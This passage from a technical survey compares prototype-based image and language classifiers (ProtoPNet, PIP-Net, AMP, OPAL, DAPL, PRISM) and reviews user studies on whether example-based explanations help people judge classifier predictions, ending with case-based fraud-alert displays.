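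A ProtoPNet prototype corresponds to one grid cell, so it can't fit a part that changes shape or spreads over several cells. ProtoViT (2024), the network in the experiment with car prototypes, uses a vision transformer as its backbone and matches each prototype with a group of patches, adding up their cosine similarities. With four patches per prototype, the highest possible similarity is 4. This match is more flexible, but the test by Tomczyk and colleagues with isolated regions showed that it doesn't necessarily depend on those patches alone.

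### Three networks under the same conditions

Schlinge and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with the same backbone (ResNet-50), the same 7 by 7 grid and the same alterations of the training images. They evaluated the networks with 22 measures, 13 of them new to this field. Most of the measures concern the five highest-scoring prototypes for each photograph, because a person would normally see only a few.

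To measure stability, they slightly changed each photograph's brightness, contrast and colour, added noise, blurred it a little and compressed it, all at once. The relative change in a prototype's similarity is |s − s′| / s, where s is the similarity before the changes and s′ is the similarity afterwards. They also recorded how far the best match moved across the grid. To check whether prototypes differ, they compared the places where the five prototypes reach their highest similarity. Other measures show how much of a highlighted region lies on the background, and whether a prototype covers the same labelled part of the bird in different photographs.

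The length of an explanation is the number of prototypes whose similarity is more than a tenth of the highest. If the highest similarity is 6, every prototype above 0.6 counts. The table gives averages over four training runs. The animal photographs come from the NICO dataset, which the researchers split so that training and test images have different backgrounds.

| Images | Measure | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
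|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | Accuracy | 70.2% | 67.3% | 74.0% |
| 200 bird species | Length | 1,348 | 168 | 68 |
| 196 car models | Accuracy | 82.6% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| 196 car models | Length | 1,198 | 170 | 69 |
| 10 kinds of animal | Accuracy | 90.0% | 89.9% | 91.4% |
| 10 kinds of animal | Length | 16 | 3 | 71 |

PIP-Net was the most accurate on all three datasets. Its prototypes also changed least under the alterations, as expected from its training, and they peaked in clearly separate places. Its explanations were the shortest of any network's for birds and cars but by far the longest for the animals. Their length was nearly the same on every dataset, at about 1.4 prototypes per grid cell, so it probably depends more on grid size than on task difficulty.

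Higher accuracy didn't always come with better prototypes. On the birds, PIP-Net was almost four points more accurate than ProtoPNet, but its highlighted regions included more background. On the cars, ProtoPool was slightly more accurate than ProtoPNet, but its prototypes often focused on the background. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that networks with shared prototypes tend to pick up backgrounds because many classes share the same backgrounds. In all three networks, a prototype often covered different parts of the bird in different photographs, so a person who learns from one photograph that a prototype stands for the beak may be wrong about the next.

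Schlinge and colleagues also tried a pruning step from the original ProtoPNet paper, which removes prototypes that seem to show background. Removing about 108 of the 2,000 bird prototypes lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 69.1%. They take this as a sign that such prototypes matter to the classification, but the evidence is weak because accuracy varied by more than a point between training runs, and accuracy on the animal photographs rose slightly after pruning.

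Testing the networks under the same conditions makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show each network at its best. Accuracy on birds and cars was 5–10 points lower than in the original reports, and the original PIP-Net used a finer grid of 28 by 28 cells. The background figures also depend on PRP, the method that traces a similarity back to the pixels. In the researchers' own test, PRP only partly captured the relevant pixels.

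### Why the prototypes of a class become alike

Lin and Wright (2026) give an example in *Diverse by Design* where six of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for a species show nearly the same wing pattern. In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute such redundancy to neural collapse, in which a class's features gather at the class mean late in training. They argue that, in the limit, every patch of every woodpecker photograph would have the same feature vector, the woodpecker mean. Since a prototype matches best when it coincides with a patch vector, all ten woodpecker prototypes would end up at that point. They consider this inevitable unless something makes it impossible, and expect the classification loss to outweigh any extra loss that only discourages similar prototypes.

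Jia and colleagues assume that collapse applies to every patch, so that a patch of sky would have the same vector as a patch of wing, but Papyan and colleagues observed it in the vector that represents a whole photograph. Whole-photograph vectors can be nearly identical even if the patches within each photograph differ. Many networks also finish training long before they would collapse. A simpler explanation for the redundancy is that nothing in ProtoPNet's loss requires the ten prototypes to differ. The experiments by Jia and colleagues measure accuracy and the quality of explanations, so they can't show which account of the redundancy is right.

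Their remedy doesn't depend on the cause. In their network, AMP, the prototypes of a class must all have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another, so no two can coincide. The set of all groups of vectors that meet these conditions is the Stiefel manifold, and each training step keeps the prototypes on it. If u_k is the k-th prototype of class c and f is a patch's feature vector, the class score is

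score_c = Σ_k σ_k · max over patches of (u_k · f)²

Training can reduce each weight σ_k to zero, so a class can use fewer prototypes than the ten it starts with. Most bird photographs activated three prototypes, and most car photographs activated four.

Requiring prototypes to be perpendicular doesn't fix their directions. Suppose a class has two prototypes, both with a weight of 1, and a patch has the feature vector (3,4). If the prototypes are (1,0) and (0,1), they contribute 9 and 16. If they are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), they contribute 25 and 0. The total is 25 in both cases, so the same score can have two quite different explanations. Jia and colleagues therefore add two losses to AMP. One concentrates each prototype's response in a small area, and the other penalises overlap between the areas.

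Squaring causes another problem, because values of 5 and −5 contribute equally. AMP illustrates a prototype with the training patch that has the highest squared value. That patch's value could in principle have the opposite sign from the input patch's, and the two patches would then be dissimilar in the usual sense.

With a ResNet-50 backbone, AMP classified 88.4% of the birds correctly, compared with 84.0% for ProtoPNet. Making the prototypes perpendicular seems to improve both accuracy and consistency, which measures how regularly a prototype falls on the same labelled part of the bird. Without this constraint, AMP's accuracy fell to 85.2% and its consistency fell from 76.8 to 65.0. Participants in a 50-person study rated AMP's explanations as more diverse and more concise than ProtoPNet's, which is evidence of plausibility.

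### Different directions and different places

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed prototypes instead of learning them. Each class has five, so for 200 species the network describes a photograph with 1,000 numbers, and each of the 1,000 coordinate axes is a prototype. Training adjusts only the layers that compute the numbers. As in PIP-Net, a softmax in each grid cell gives the prototypes shares that sum to 1, and each prototype's number is its highest share in any cell. The network scales the list of numbers to length 1 and chooses the class with the closest anchor. Each class's anchor is fixed, with the value 1/√5 at the class's five positions and 0 elsewhere. OPAL needs one training stage and one loss, compared with three stages for ProtoPNet.

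The anchor encourages a class to use all five prototypes. If the five numbers form a vector of length r, its match with the anchor is r when they are all equal, but only r/√5, about 0.45r, when four of them are zero. However, all five prototypes could still respond to the same patch. Carretero and colleagues measure this with a collapse score:

1 − (number of different cells where the prototypes peak − 1) / (number of prototypes − 1)

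The score is 0% if all five prototypes peak in different cells and 100% if they all peak in the same one. OPAL averaged 1.7% on the birds. When the researchers removed the softmax but kept the perpendicular prototypes, the average rose to 77.3%, meaning the five prototypes peaked in about two different cells on average.

Perpendicular prototypes don't necessarily represent different pieces of evidence. The vectors (1,0) and (0,1) are perpendicular, but a patch at (1,1) is equally close to both. AMP's geometric constraint likewise keeps the prototypes apart in feature space but doesn't ensure that they match different parts of the photograph.

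A low collapse score doesn't prove that prototypes use different evidence either, because two neighbouring cells on the same wing count as different places. The softmax also makes a low score likely, because prototypes that peak in the same cell must share a total of 1. When Carretero and colleagues used ten prototypes per class, a few ended up on the background, perhaps because the object had no more distinctive parts.

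Another of their experiments shows that accuracy is a poor measure of prototype quality. They removed the softmax and replaced each prototype's highest value with its average over the photograph. Accuracy on the birds fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%, but consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3. Stability, which here means how well a prototype stays on the same part despite added noise, fell from 75.9 to 65.1.

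Lin and Wright's network, DAPL, gives the prototypes of each species different inputs to encourage them to differ. Its features pass through ten attention heads, which each combine information from the patches differently. The first prototype of every species uses only the first head's output, the second uses only the second head's, and so on. An additional loss makes the heads more distinct. The full version has another loss that penalises responses to the background and needs a mask of the bird in each training photograph. The heads may well specialise, but attention mixes information from the whole photograph, so a response in the cell containing the beak need not come from the beak.

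Lin and Wright propose two measures based on the 15 labelled parts of a bird. A prototype counts as covering a part if its highlighted region includes more than 20% of the part's area. Coverage combines P, the share of prototypes that cover at least one part, with R, the share of parts that at least one prototype covers:

coverage = 2PR / (P + R)

If 8 of 10 prototypes cover something and together they reach 6 of the 15 parts, then P is 0.8, R is 0.4 and coverage is 0.53. The second measure is

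diversity = 1 − (redundancy + imbalance) / 2

where redundancy is the overlap between prototypes that cover the same part, and imbalance is higher when the prototypes concentrate on a few parts.

| Network | Accuracy | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.1% | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| ProtoPShare | 74.4% | 0.594 | 0.184 |
| PIXPNET | 76.7% | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| DAPL without masks | 81.6% | 0.589 | 0.277 |
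| DAPL with masks | 81.7% | 0.596 | 0.427 |

DAPL with masks balances the three figures best, but its coverage is almost the same as that of ProtoPShare, a network that merges similar ProtoPNet prototypes. DAPL's diversity depends heavily on the masks, which the other networks in the table don't use. PIXPNET has the highest diversity and the lowest coverage, so its prototypes are spread out but miss most of the labelled parts.

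The diversity formula can also give a good score to useless prototypes. Suppose all ten prototypes are identical and each highlights the entire bird. Redundancy is then 1, but imbalance is 0 because every part has the same number of prototypes. Diversity is 0.5, higher than for any network in the table, and coverage is a perfect 1. A limit on the size of the highlighted regions would rule this case out, but the example shows why people need to look at the pictures as well as the two scores.

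Each group thus introduced measures suited to the fault it wanted to correct. Even the results for one network on one set of photographs vary widely between papers:

| Comparison | ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds | Best prototype network compared |
|---|---|---|
| Schlinge and colleagues | 70.2% | PIP-Net, 74.0% |
| Lin and Wright | 76.1% | DAPL, 81.7% |
| Carretero and colleagues | 79.2% | OPAL, 85.6% |
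| Jia and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 84.0% | AMP, 88.4% |

The backbones, image sizes and training settings differ between rows, which is why ProtoPNet in the last row is more accurate than DAPL in the second. Chen and colleagues originally reported 80.1% for ProtoPNet with the same type of backbone as DAPL. Against that figure, DAPL's lead would be 1.6 points instead of 5.6. Consistency scores are also hard to compare across papers. ProtoPNet scores 56.0 in the paper on AMP but 28.3 in the paper on OPAL, so AMP's 76.8 and OPAL's 50.5 don't show which of the two has more consistent prototypes.

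### How many similarities guarantee the class

None of these measures shows whether the displayed prototypes are enough to determine the prediction. Soria and colleagues address this question with abductive latent explanations. These are sufficient reasons, like those of Barceló and colleagues, but they guarantee the class by fixing facts about an input's feature vectors instead of its pixels.

Their invented penguin network illustrates the calculation. The first image, a royal penguin, has a similarity of 8 to the royal beak, 3 to the emperor's neck patch, and lower similarities to the other three prototypes. If a person sees only the royal beak, each of the other similarities could be anything from 0 to 8. In the worst case for the prediction, the emperor penguin scores 216 and the royal penguin 120, so the royal beak alone doesn't guarantee the class.

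If the person also sees the neck patch, the remaining similarities can be at most 3. Even in the worst case, the royal penguin now wins by 95 to 81, so two prototypes are enough to guarantee the class. The second image, which the network classifies as an emperor penguin, has similarities of 8, 7, 6, 2 and 1. With only the top three, the royal penguin could still win by 170 to 130, so the person needs the top four to be certain of the class.

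Soria and colleagues can shorten explanations by using the distances between prototypes, which are known once training ends. A patch's distance to one prototype then limits its distances to many others. Suppose a patch is 0.1 away from prototype A, and A is 2 away from prototype B. By the triangle inequality, the patch is between 1.9 and 2.1 away from B, so its similarity to B in ProtoPNet's formula is between 0.20 and 0.24. But ProtoPNet uses the highest similarity over all patches, and another patch might be much closer to B. The explanation therefore consists of patch-prototype pairs, and may need many of them to rule this out.

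This method also works better when prototypes are redundant, because if two prototypes nearly coincide, a patch's distance to one almost determines its distance to the other. A short guarantee therefore does not indicate that the evidence is varied.

Since an average of 239 similarities are needed for the birds, a display of the top five or ten shows only part of the evidence. Choosing the most similar prototypes isn't the best way to select them, because a prototype with a lower similarity and a larger weight can matter more. A program could calculate the worst case for each photograph and tell the viewer whether the displayed prototypes are enough to determine the class.

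### Prototypes for text

Text classifiers can use prototypes much as image classifiers do. When a network rates the sentiment of a review, closeness to "very positive" prototypes and distance from negative ones can both raise the "very positive" score. The explanation can include training texts that resemble the review and the words that mattered most for the match.

A language model is also a classifier, and its classes are the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISM, a family of language models that use prototypes and have between 130 million and 1.6 billion parameters. ProtoPNet's design would need too many weights for a language model because it has one for every pair of prototype and class. With 10,000 prototypes and 50,000 tokens, that would be 500 million weights.

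PRISM instead adds up the prototypes themselves. Let z be the feature vector that the backbone computes from the text so far. The model finds the few prototypes p_i with the highest cosine similarity to z, multiplies each by its similarity a_i, and adds them together. Whatever is left of z is the residual, r. The output layer, W, then gives the token scores as

W z = W r + Σ_i a_i W p_i

so each active prototype has its own contribution to the score of every token. For a sentence about a child mending something with a little of an unnamed ingredient, the model gives high probabilities to continuations such as "glue", "love" and "patience", and a person can see which prototypes favour which word.

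The residual makes this sum exact whatever the prototypes are. Suppose z is (3,4). With the single prototype (5,0), the cosine similarity is 0.6, the contribution is (3,0) and the residual is (0,4). With the prototype (0,5), the contribution is (0,4) and the residual is (3,0). Both sums are (3,4), so all the token scores are the same. Once the backbone has computed z, the prototypes have no effect on the prediction. They affect it only through training, where their losses also affect the backbone.

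PRISM's explanations are therefore built in only in a weaker sense. In ProtoPNet, changing a prototype changes the scores, but in PRISM the residual makes up the difference. Training penalises large residuals, but Ley and colleagues acknowledge that when the residual dominates, the model uses information the prototypes don't capture. A useful display would therefore include the residual's share of each prediction.

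It also affects how to read the accuracy results. After training on up to 50 billion tokens, PRISM models matched or beat comparable ordinary models on average, or came within 2.5 percentage points of them. An earlier description, *PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025), put the gap at up to 5% on both validation loss and benchmarks. These results show that the extra losses did little damage to the backbone, but they aren't evidence that a few prototypes alone can predict the next token.

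Two of the losses tie the prototypes to real text. They work like R₁ and R₂ in the 2017 network for handwritten digits, but use feature vectors from the current batch of text instead of encoded images. PRISM has no projection step. Ley and colleagues reason that a position in a text has only one observed next token, while a prototype should stand for a range of plausible ones. They therefore treat each prototype as the centre of a group, as KMEx does, and illustrate it with the passages closest to it. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then writes a short label for the prototype, based mainly on these passages and the tokens the prototype favours.

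To check whether the prototypes had stayed close to real text, Ley and colleagues searched a large amount of validation text for the closest feature vector to each prototype. The average cosine similarity was between 0.94 and 1.00 in their larger experiments. A similarity of 0.94 corresponds to an angle of about 20°, which is small for vectors with hundreds of entries. But training directly increases this similarity, so a high value was likely. One close match can also give a prototype a high score, even if its other neighbours have little in common. And because the check used validation text, it doesn't establish that any particular training passage influenced the prototype.

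People can also remove a prototype's contribution from the sum while leaving the residual unchanged. Ley and colleagues report that this can suppress unwanted behaviour without further training or a measurable loss in text quality. This test is better evidence than a label or a similar passage because it changes the output, but its result still depends on how training divided the information between the prototypes and the residual. In the example above, removing the prototype (5,0) would remove the first number of z but not the second, so any unwanted behaviour that depended on the second would continue.

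## What people could do with examples and prototypes

Researchers can calculate coverage, consistency and stability without showing anyone a prototype, but they need participants and a task to find out whether examples help people. Some studies test whether people can judge if the classifier is right, and others test whether they can predict which class it will choose. Researchers have also asked people whether two image patches look alike, and how useful or clear they find an explanation. People can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

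### Accepting or rejecting a label

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people recruited online to accept or reject a classifier's labels. Of these, 161 judged labels for ImageNet photographs, about half of which show man-made objects, and 159 judged labels for photographs of 120 dog breeds from the Stanford Dogs dataset. The classifier, a ResNet-34, labels about 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

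All participants saw the photograph, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence in it. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw the three training images of the predicted class that were nearest to the photograph, measured by Euclidean distance in the feature space of the last convolutional layer. The other three groups also saw heat maps, each group from a different method. GradCAM and extremal perturbation mark the pixels that mattered to the prediction. The third method marks the most prominent object in the picture without using the classifier.

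For each dataset, the researchers chose 150 photographs that the network classified correctly, 150 that it got wrong, and 150 adversarial examples, which it also got wrong. The table shows how often people made the right decision.

| Display | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
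| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people who saw neighbours did significantly better than those who saw GradCAM or the prominent-object map. Their lead over people who saw only the confidence score is about two standard errors, so chance is a possible but unlikely explanation. On dogs, people who saw neighbours did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence score. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. No group reached that score on dogs.

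Accuracy depends on both how well people distinguish right labels from wrong ones and how readily they accept labels in general. Readers can separate these effects using the results for ordinary photographs, which exclude the adversarial examples.

| Dataset and display | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, confidence only | 85.6% | 39.2% | 46.4 |
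| ImageNet, neighbours | 89.3% | 36.7% | 52.6 |
| Dogs, confidence only | 75.1% | 58.3% | 16.8 |
| Dogs, neighbours | 79.6% | 67.0% | 12.6 |

Someone who accepts every label, or decides by tossing a coin, accepts right and wrong labels at about the same rate, so the difference is about zero. On ImageNet, people who saw neighbours accepted more of the right labels and slightly fewer of the wrong ones. On dogs, they accepted more of both, and the increase was larger for the wrong labels. Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept a classifier's answer that they should reject.

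In one ImageNet example, the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet". The closest lorikeets in the training data had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so anyone could see the mismatch. But two dog breeds can look nearly identical to someone who doesn't know them. Even when the predicted breed is wrong, the nearest-neighbour search finds the dogs of that breed that most resemble the one in the photograph, so a better search can make a wrong label more convincing.

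Even on ImageNet, the neighbours clearly helped only with mistakes that the network made with low confidence, where people already had reason to doubt the label. When the network was wrong with a confidence below 30%, people who saw neighbours rejected 88.6% of its labels, compared with 78.6% for people who saw only the confidence score. When it was wrong with a confidence between 40% and 60%, people who saw neighbours rejected fewer labels, 55.0% against 59.2%. At a confidence of at least 80%, they rejected 44.8% of the wrong labels, against 43.2% for people who saw only the score.

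The test contained far more mistakes than a user would normally see, so Nguyen and colleagues also weighted the results for ordinary photographs by how often each kind occurs in the original datasets. With these weights, neighbours became the best display for dogs, at 82.9%. A simple program that accepted every label with at least 50% confidence scored 81.1%, and people who saw a heat map or only the confidence score did worse than the program.

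The ranking changed because the network classifies about 71% of the dog photographs correctly and with high confidence. People shown neighbours accepted 97.5% of these labels, compared with 86.7% for people shown only the confidence score, and this alone raises their weighted accuracy by 7.7 points. So the neighbours made people more accurate overall but worse at noticing mistakes. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed mistake does.

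All the groups saw the label and its confidence, so these can't explain the differences between groups. Before every question, everyone also saw a definition of the predicted class and three training images of it that the network had classified with high confidence, so even the "confidence only" group had seen examples. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of having the closest examples next to the photograph, compared with only having seen three clear examples beforehand, rather than the benefit of examples over no examples.

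Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw GradCAM maps. These groups are too small to establish which explanation helps more, and no experts worked with the confidence score alone. The experts who saw neighbours scored almost the same as lay people who saw them, which suggests that knowing how the search works helps little beyond being able to recognise the objects.

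### Neighbours from several probable classes

A display that shows neighbours only from the predicted class can't show that another class fits better. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) cite an earlier experiment on the 200 bird species in which people who saw such a display accepted 81.5% of the wrong labels. The display in *PCNN* shows one neighbour from each of the classes the classifier ranks as most probable.

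One example is an elegant tern that a classifier labels "Caspian tern". Five photographs of Caspian terns all look much like the bird, so the label seems right. If one of the five shows an elegant tern instead, a person can see a closer match and reject the label. The classifier ranked the correct species among its ten most probable classes for 98.6% of the bird photographs, so the correct species is usually available for such a comparison.

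In a study with 60 people, those who saw five neighbours from the predicted class correctly accepted or rejected 54.6% of the labels. Those who saw one neighbour from each of the five most probable classes were correct for 64.6%. Both displays contained five images, so the number of examples can't explain the gain. But the second display also showed which other classes were most probable, and some of the improvement may come from this information rather than from comparing the birds.

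Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced over-reliance. Whether it would carry over to everyday use depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Suppose people with the first display accept 90% of right labels and 80% of wrong ones, and people with the second accept 80% and 50%. If half the labels are wrong, switching to the second display raises accuracy from 55% to 65%. If only 5% are wrong, switching lowers accuracy from 86.5% to 78.5%, even though people with the second display are better at telling right labels from wrong ones. The result on dogs was the reverse, with neighbours making people worse at telling right labels from wrong ones but more accurate on a realistic mix of photographs.

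The researchers also gave the neighbours to a second network trained to judge whether two photographs show the same class. They multiplied the classifier's probability for each of the ten most probable classes by the second network's score for that class's nearest neighbour. This raised accuracy on birds from 85.8% to 88.6% for a strong classifier and from 63.0% to 74.5% for a weaker one. On dogs, the gain was at most about one point. The bird neighbours therefore contain evidence that can correct some of the classifier's mistakes, but the second network learned what to look for from thousands of labelled pairs, and most people have had no such training.

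### Marking the part that matters

A display can also mark which part of the neighbour matters. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, showed 163 people 24 ImageNet photographs that a classifier had mislabelled, mixed with eight it had labelled correctly. Each came with one training image as the explanation. For half of the mistakes, the display also had boxes around an important part of the photograph and a similar part of the training image. People rated how far they agreed that the label was correct, from 1 to 5.

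The researchers split the mistakes into two sets, and each person saw one set with boxes and the other without. Their main significant result was that people rated the boxed images in one set as more correct than the boxed images in the other (1.93 against 1.77). This compares different photographs, so it can't isolate the effect of the boxes.

In a later analysis of photographs that people had found ambiguous, the boxes raised the average rating for the four in one set from 2.83 to 3.04. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data and used a one-sided test (p = 0.036). A two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.07, so the evidence is weak.

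The classifier labelled one ambiguous photograph, of a pie decorated with lemons, as "lemon". Kenny and colleagues think it makes sense for people to rate this label as more correct once a box shows that the classifier focused on the lemons. The same effect could be harmful where the official label is the only acceptable answer. Everyone in the study saw a neighbour with every photograph, so the results don't show what the neighbours contributed.

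### Prototypes and trust in wrong predictions

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran similar tests with part-prototypes. They compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with heat maps from GradCAM and from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of an image. They recruited 50 participants for each test through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants saw photographs of bird species without the class names, so that they would have to rely on the explanations.

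In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four classes and had to choose the correct class, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The last column of the table covers only photographs that the network classified correctly.

| Explanation | Believed when right | Believed when wrong | Difference | Chose the correct class of four |
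|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 | 45.6% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 | 71.2% |

For every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to read evidence as support for what they already believe or have just heard. But the explanations may not have caused all of this trust. The study had no group that saw predictions without explanations, because a prediction with no class name and no explanation would give people nothing to judge. In the 2021 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, which used different datasets and tasks, people who saw only a confidence score and no explanation still accepted 58% of the wrong labels for ordinary dog photographs.

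People using ProtoPNet's prototypes found the right answer about half the time in the distinction task, but they may not have been judging which class was correct. The network had classified these images correctly, so the correct class was also the class it chose, and a person could succeed by picking the explanation with the strongest match. Only images the network gets wrong can show whether people can identify the correct class rather than the network's choice. When Kim and colleagues ran the task on such images, accuracy fell to 26.4% for GradCAM, about the same as guessing, and to 32.0% for BagNet. They did not run that version with either prototype network.

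The researchers also had to simplify the explanations. People who judged ProtoPNet saw pairs of prototypes and matching image regions, without the weights and most of the other technical detail. A full ProtoTree explanation can have ten steps, but participants in the distinction task made only the last two decisions. When people had to find the first step they disagreed with in a ProtoTree explanation, they judged only 52.8% of the predictions correctly, which is no better than chance. They probably had trouble deciding whether a prototype was present in the photograph, rather than following the tree, since people answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly.

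### Predicting what the classifier will choose

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that these tests hid the similarity scores and asked for fine-grained ratings, which people interpret differently. They designed three tests and ran them on Mechanical Turk, with networks trained on birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs and related animals. They included networks described in earlier sections, as well as Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes can change shape to fit the image, and SPARROW, which trains its prototypes to be distinct and narrow in scope.

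In the first test, people judged whether a prototype showed a relevant part of the animal or car. In the second, they judged whether a prototype and the matching patch of a new photograph showed similar things. In the third, they saw the ten prototypes most similar to a photograph and guessed which class the network had chosen.

| Network | Prototype makes sense by itself | Prototype resembles the matching patch | People guessed the network's choice |
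|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

People correctly guessed ProtoPNet's choice 96% of the time, although they saw a resemblance in only 40% of its matches. They could guess without seeing a resemblance because the third test also showed each prototype's class number and its similarity as a percentage of the highest similarity. The instructions explained that the network chooses a class according to how similar and how frequent that class's prototypes are.

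Suppose the four most similar prototypes score 100%, 90%, 85% and 60%, and the first three belong to class 12. Without looking at a single picture, anyone can guess that the model predicts class 12. They could guess it just as easily if the prototypes for bird species showed parts of cars. The test therefore shows that people understand how ProtoPNet adds up its evidence, but not that they understand the evidence.

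The researchers showed 607 of these explanations. They kept only photographs for which the network would choose the same class using only those ten prototypes, which made the task easier. Most of ProtoPNet's decisions on birds met this condition. That is better than the worst-case calculation by Soria and colleagues might suggest, because in most real photographs the prototypes further down the list don't change the result.

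By contrast, only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds stayed the same with the ten highest prototypes, and only 39% with 100 of its 202. ProtoPool spreads each decision over many prototypes, so any display short enough to read leaves out much of the evidence. Because its classes share prototypes, the display listed the top three classes for each prototype, so people couldn't just count which class appeared most often. They guessed right less than half the time, even though the test included only photographs for which ten prototypes were enough to give the same decision. ProtoPool needs far fewer prototypes in total than ProtoPNet, but that did not make its individual decisions easier to follow.

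In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues gave 15 people a simpler task, which was to look at prototypes and say which of ten ImageNet classes they came from. Participants were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree, in which many of the prototypes on the path to a class show something other than that class. A class such as "snowmobile" is easy to recognise, particularly when some of its prototypes show the whole vehicle. The task also involved no new photograph or prediction. The result shows that people can tell what ProtoPNet's prototypes depict, but they would recognise the class just as well from random photographs of snowmobiles.

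### Whether people see the likeness

"This looks like that" explains a decision only if people can see the resemblance. In the test by Davoodi and colleagues, for every network, people saw it in fewer than half of the matches, even though the researchers had picked the prototypes most important to each classification. People could accept both of the pairs on the screen, so a low score doesn't just mean that another network's pair was better.

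Some pairs may look unlike each other because the pictures mark the wrong areas. Davoodi and colleagues replaced ProtoPNet's rectangles with outlines around the areas where the similarity map was above 70%, because a rectangle can include parts of the bird that the map doesn't highlight. An outline follows the map more closely, but Xu-Darme and colleagues showed with deletion tests that the enlarged map can itself highlight the wrong pixels, so the outline can still be in the wrong place.

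Kim and colleagues compared people's similarity ratings with the networks' scores. For ProtoTree, they found almost no correlation (0.06). For ProtoPNet, they report rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in two tests, where a negative value apparently means agreement. Neither was statistically significant, and they conclude that people and the network judge similarity differently. However, the published p-values are consistent with calculations from only about ten data points, and with so few, even moderate agreement can fail to reach significance. The evidence of a mismatch is therefore much stronger for ProtoTree than for ProtoPNet.

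Davoodi and colleagues also found that TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the seven groups of animals with just one prototype per group, even though the prototypes looked very little like the patches they matched. The researchers explain that, to be classified correctly, a photograph only has to be closer to the right prototype than to the others, which is also true of class means. A short list of prototypes is easier to read, but each prototype may have to represent so many different images that it resembles few of them.

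### How people rate explanations

People's opinions of explanations can be more favourable than their results. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate their understanding of a method on a scale where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". The average was 3.7 after the introduction and 3.8 after the task, then fell to 3.5 when participants learned how well they had done. A study that collected only the second rating would have missed this drop. Several participants said they had expected a better score, and none said they had expected a worse one.

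The participants also said they would choose a classifier without explanations over the one with explanations only if it were more accurate, on average by 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and by 10.9% for high-risk ones such as self-driving cars. The explanations had not enabled them to identify mistakes reliably, so they may have valued the explanations for other reasons, such as being able to examine a decision afterwards.

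The 15 people in the study by Sinhamahapatra and colleagues identified ProtoPNet's classes almost perfectly, but the study classed only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes, and 20% of ProtoTree's, as fully useful for this task. A person may need only two or three good prototypes to recognise a snowmobile, so a high score is little evidence that the other prototypes are useful.

### Fraud alerts, where nobody can see a likeness

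Bank transactions can't be compared by how they look. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, built a display for analysts at Rabobank, a Dutch bank, who check transactions that a model has flagged as possible fraud. It shows similar past transactions as points on a map. The distance between two points reflects how similar the transactions are, and each point's colour shows whether that transaction turned out to be fraud.

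Models sometimes treat similar records differently. If a model's first rule depends on whether the amount is above $10,000, it may treat two transactions that differ only in the amount quite differently. The researchers therefore also measured similarity by SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to the model's score. By this measure, two transactions are close if the same features raised or lowered their scores by similar amounts, much as in PCX.

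Four fraud analysts talked through their reasoning as they used the display. On a seven-point scale, they gave it an average of 5.6 for usefulness and about 6.0 for what appears to be ease of use. The study did not compare their decisions with and without the neighbours, so it doesn't show whether the display helped them catch fraud. The dashboard also showed the model's confidence and the SHAP values of the current alert, so the ratings may not reflect the neighbours alone.

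The evidence of better performance comes from simulated users. The researchers assumed that an analyst would estimate the chance of fraud from the neighbours and give closer ones more weight:

estimated chance = (sum of 1/d over the neighbours that were fraud) / (sum of 1/d over all the neighbours)

where d is a neighbour's distance from the alert. If the closest of three neighbours was fraud and the other two were not, at distances of 1, 2 and 4, the estimate is 1 / 1.75, or 57%. An analyst who ignored the distances would say 33%.

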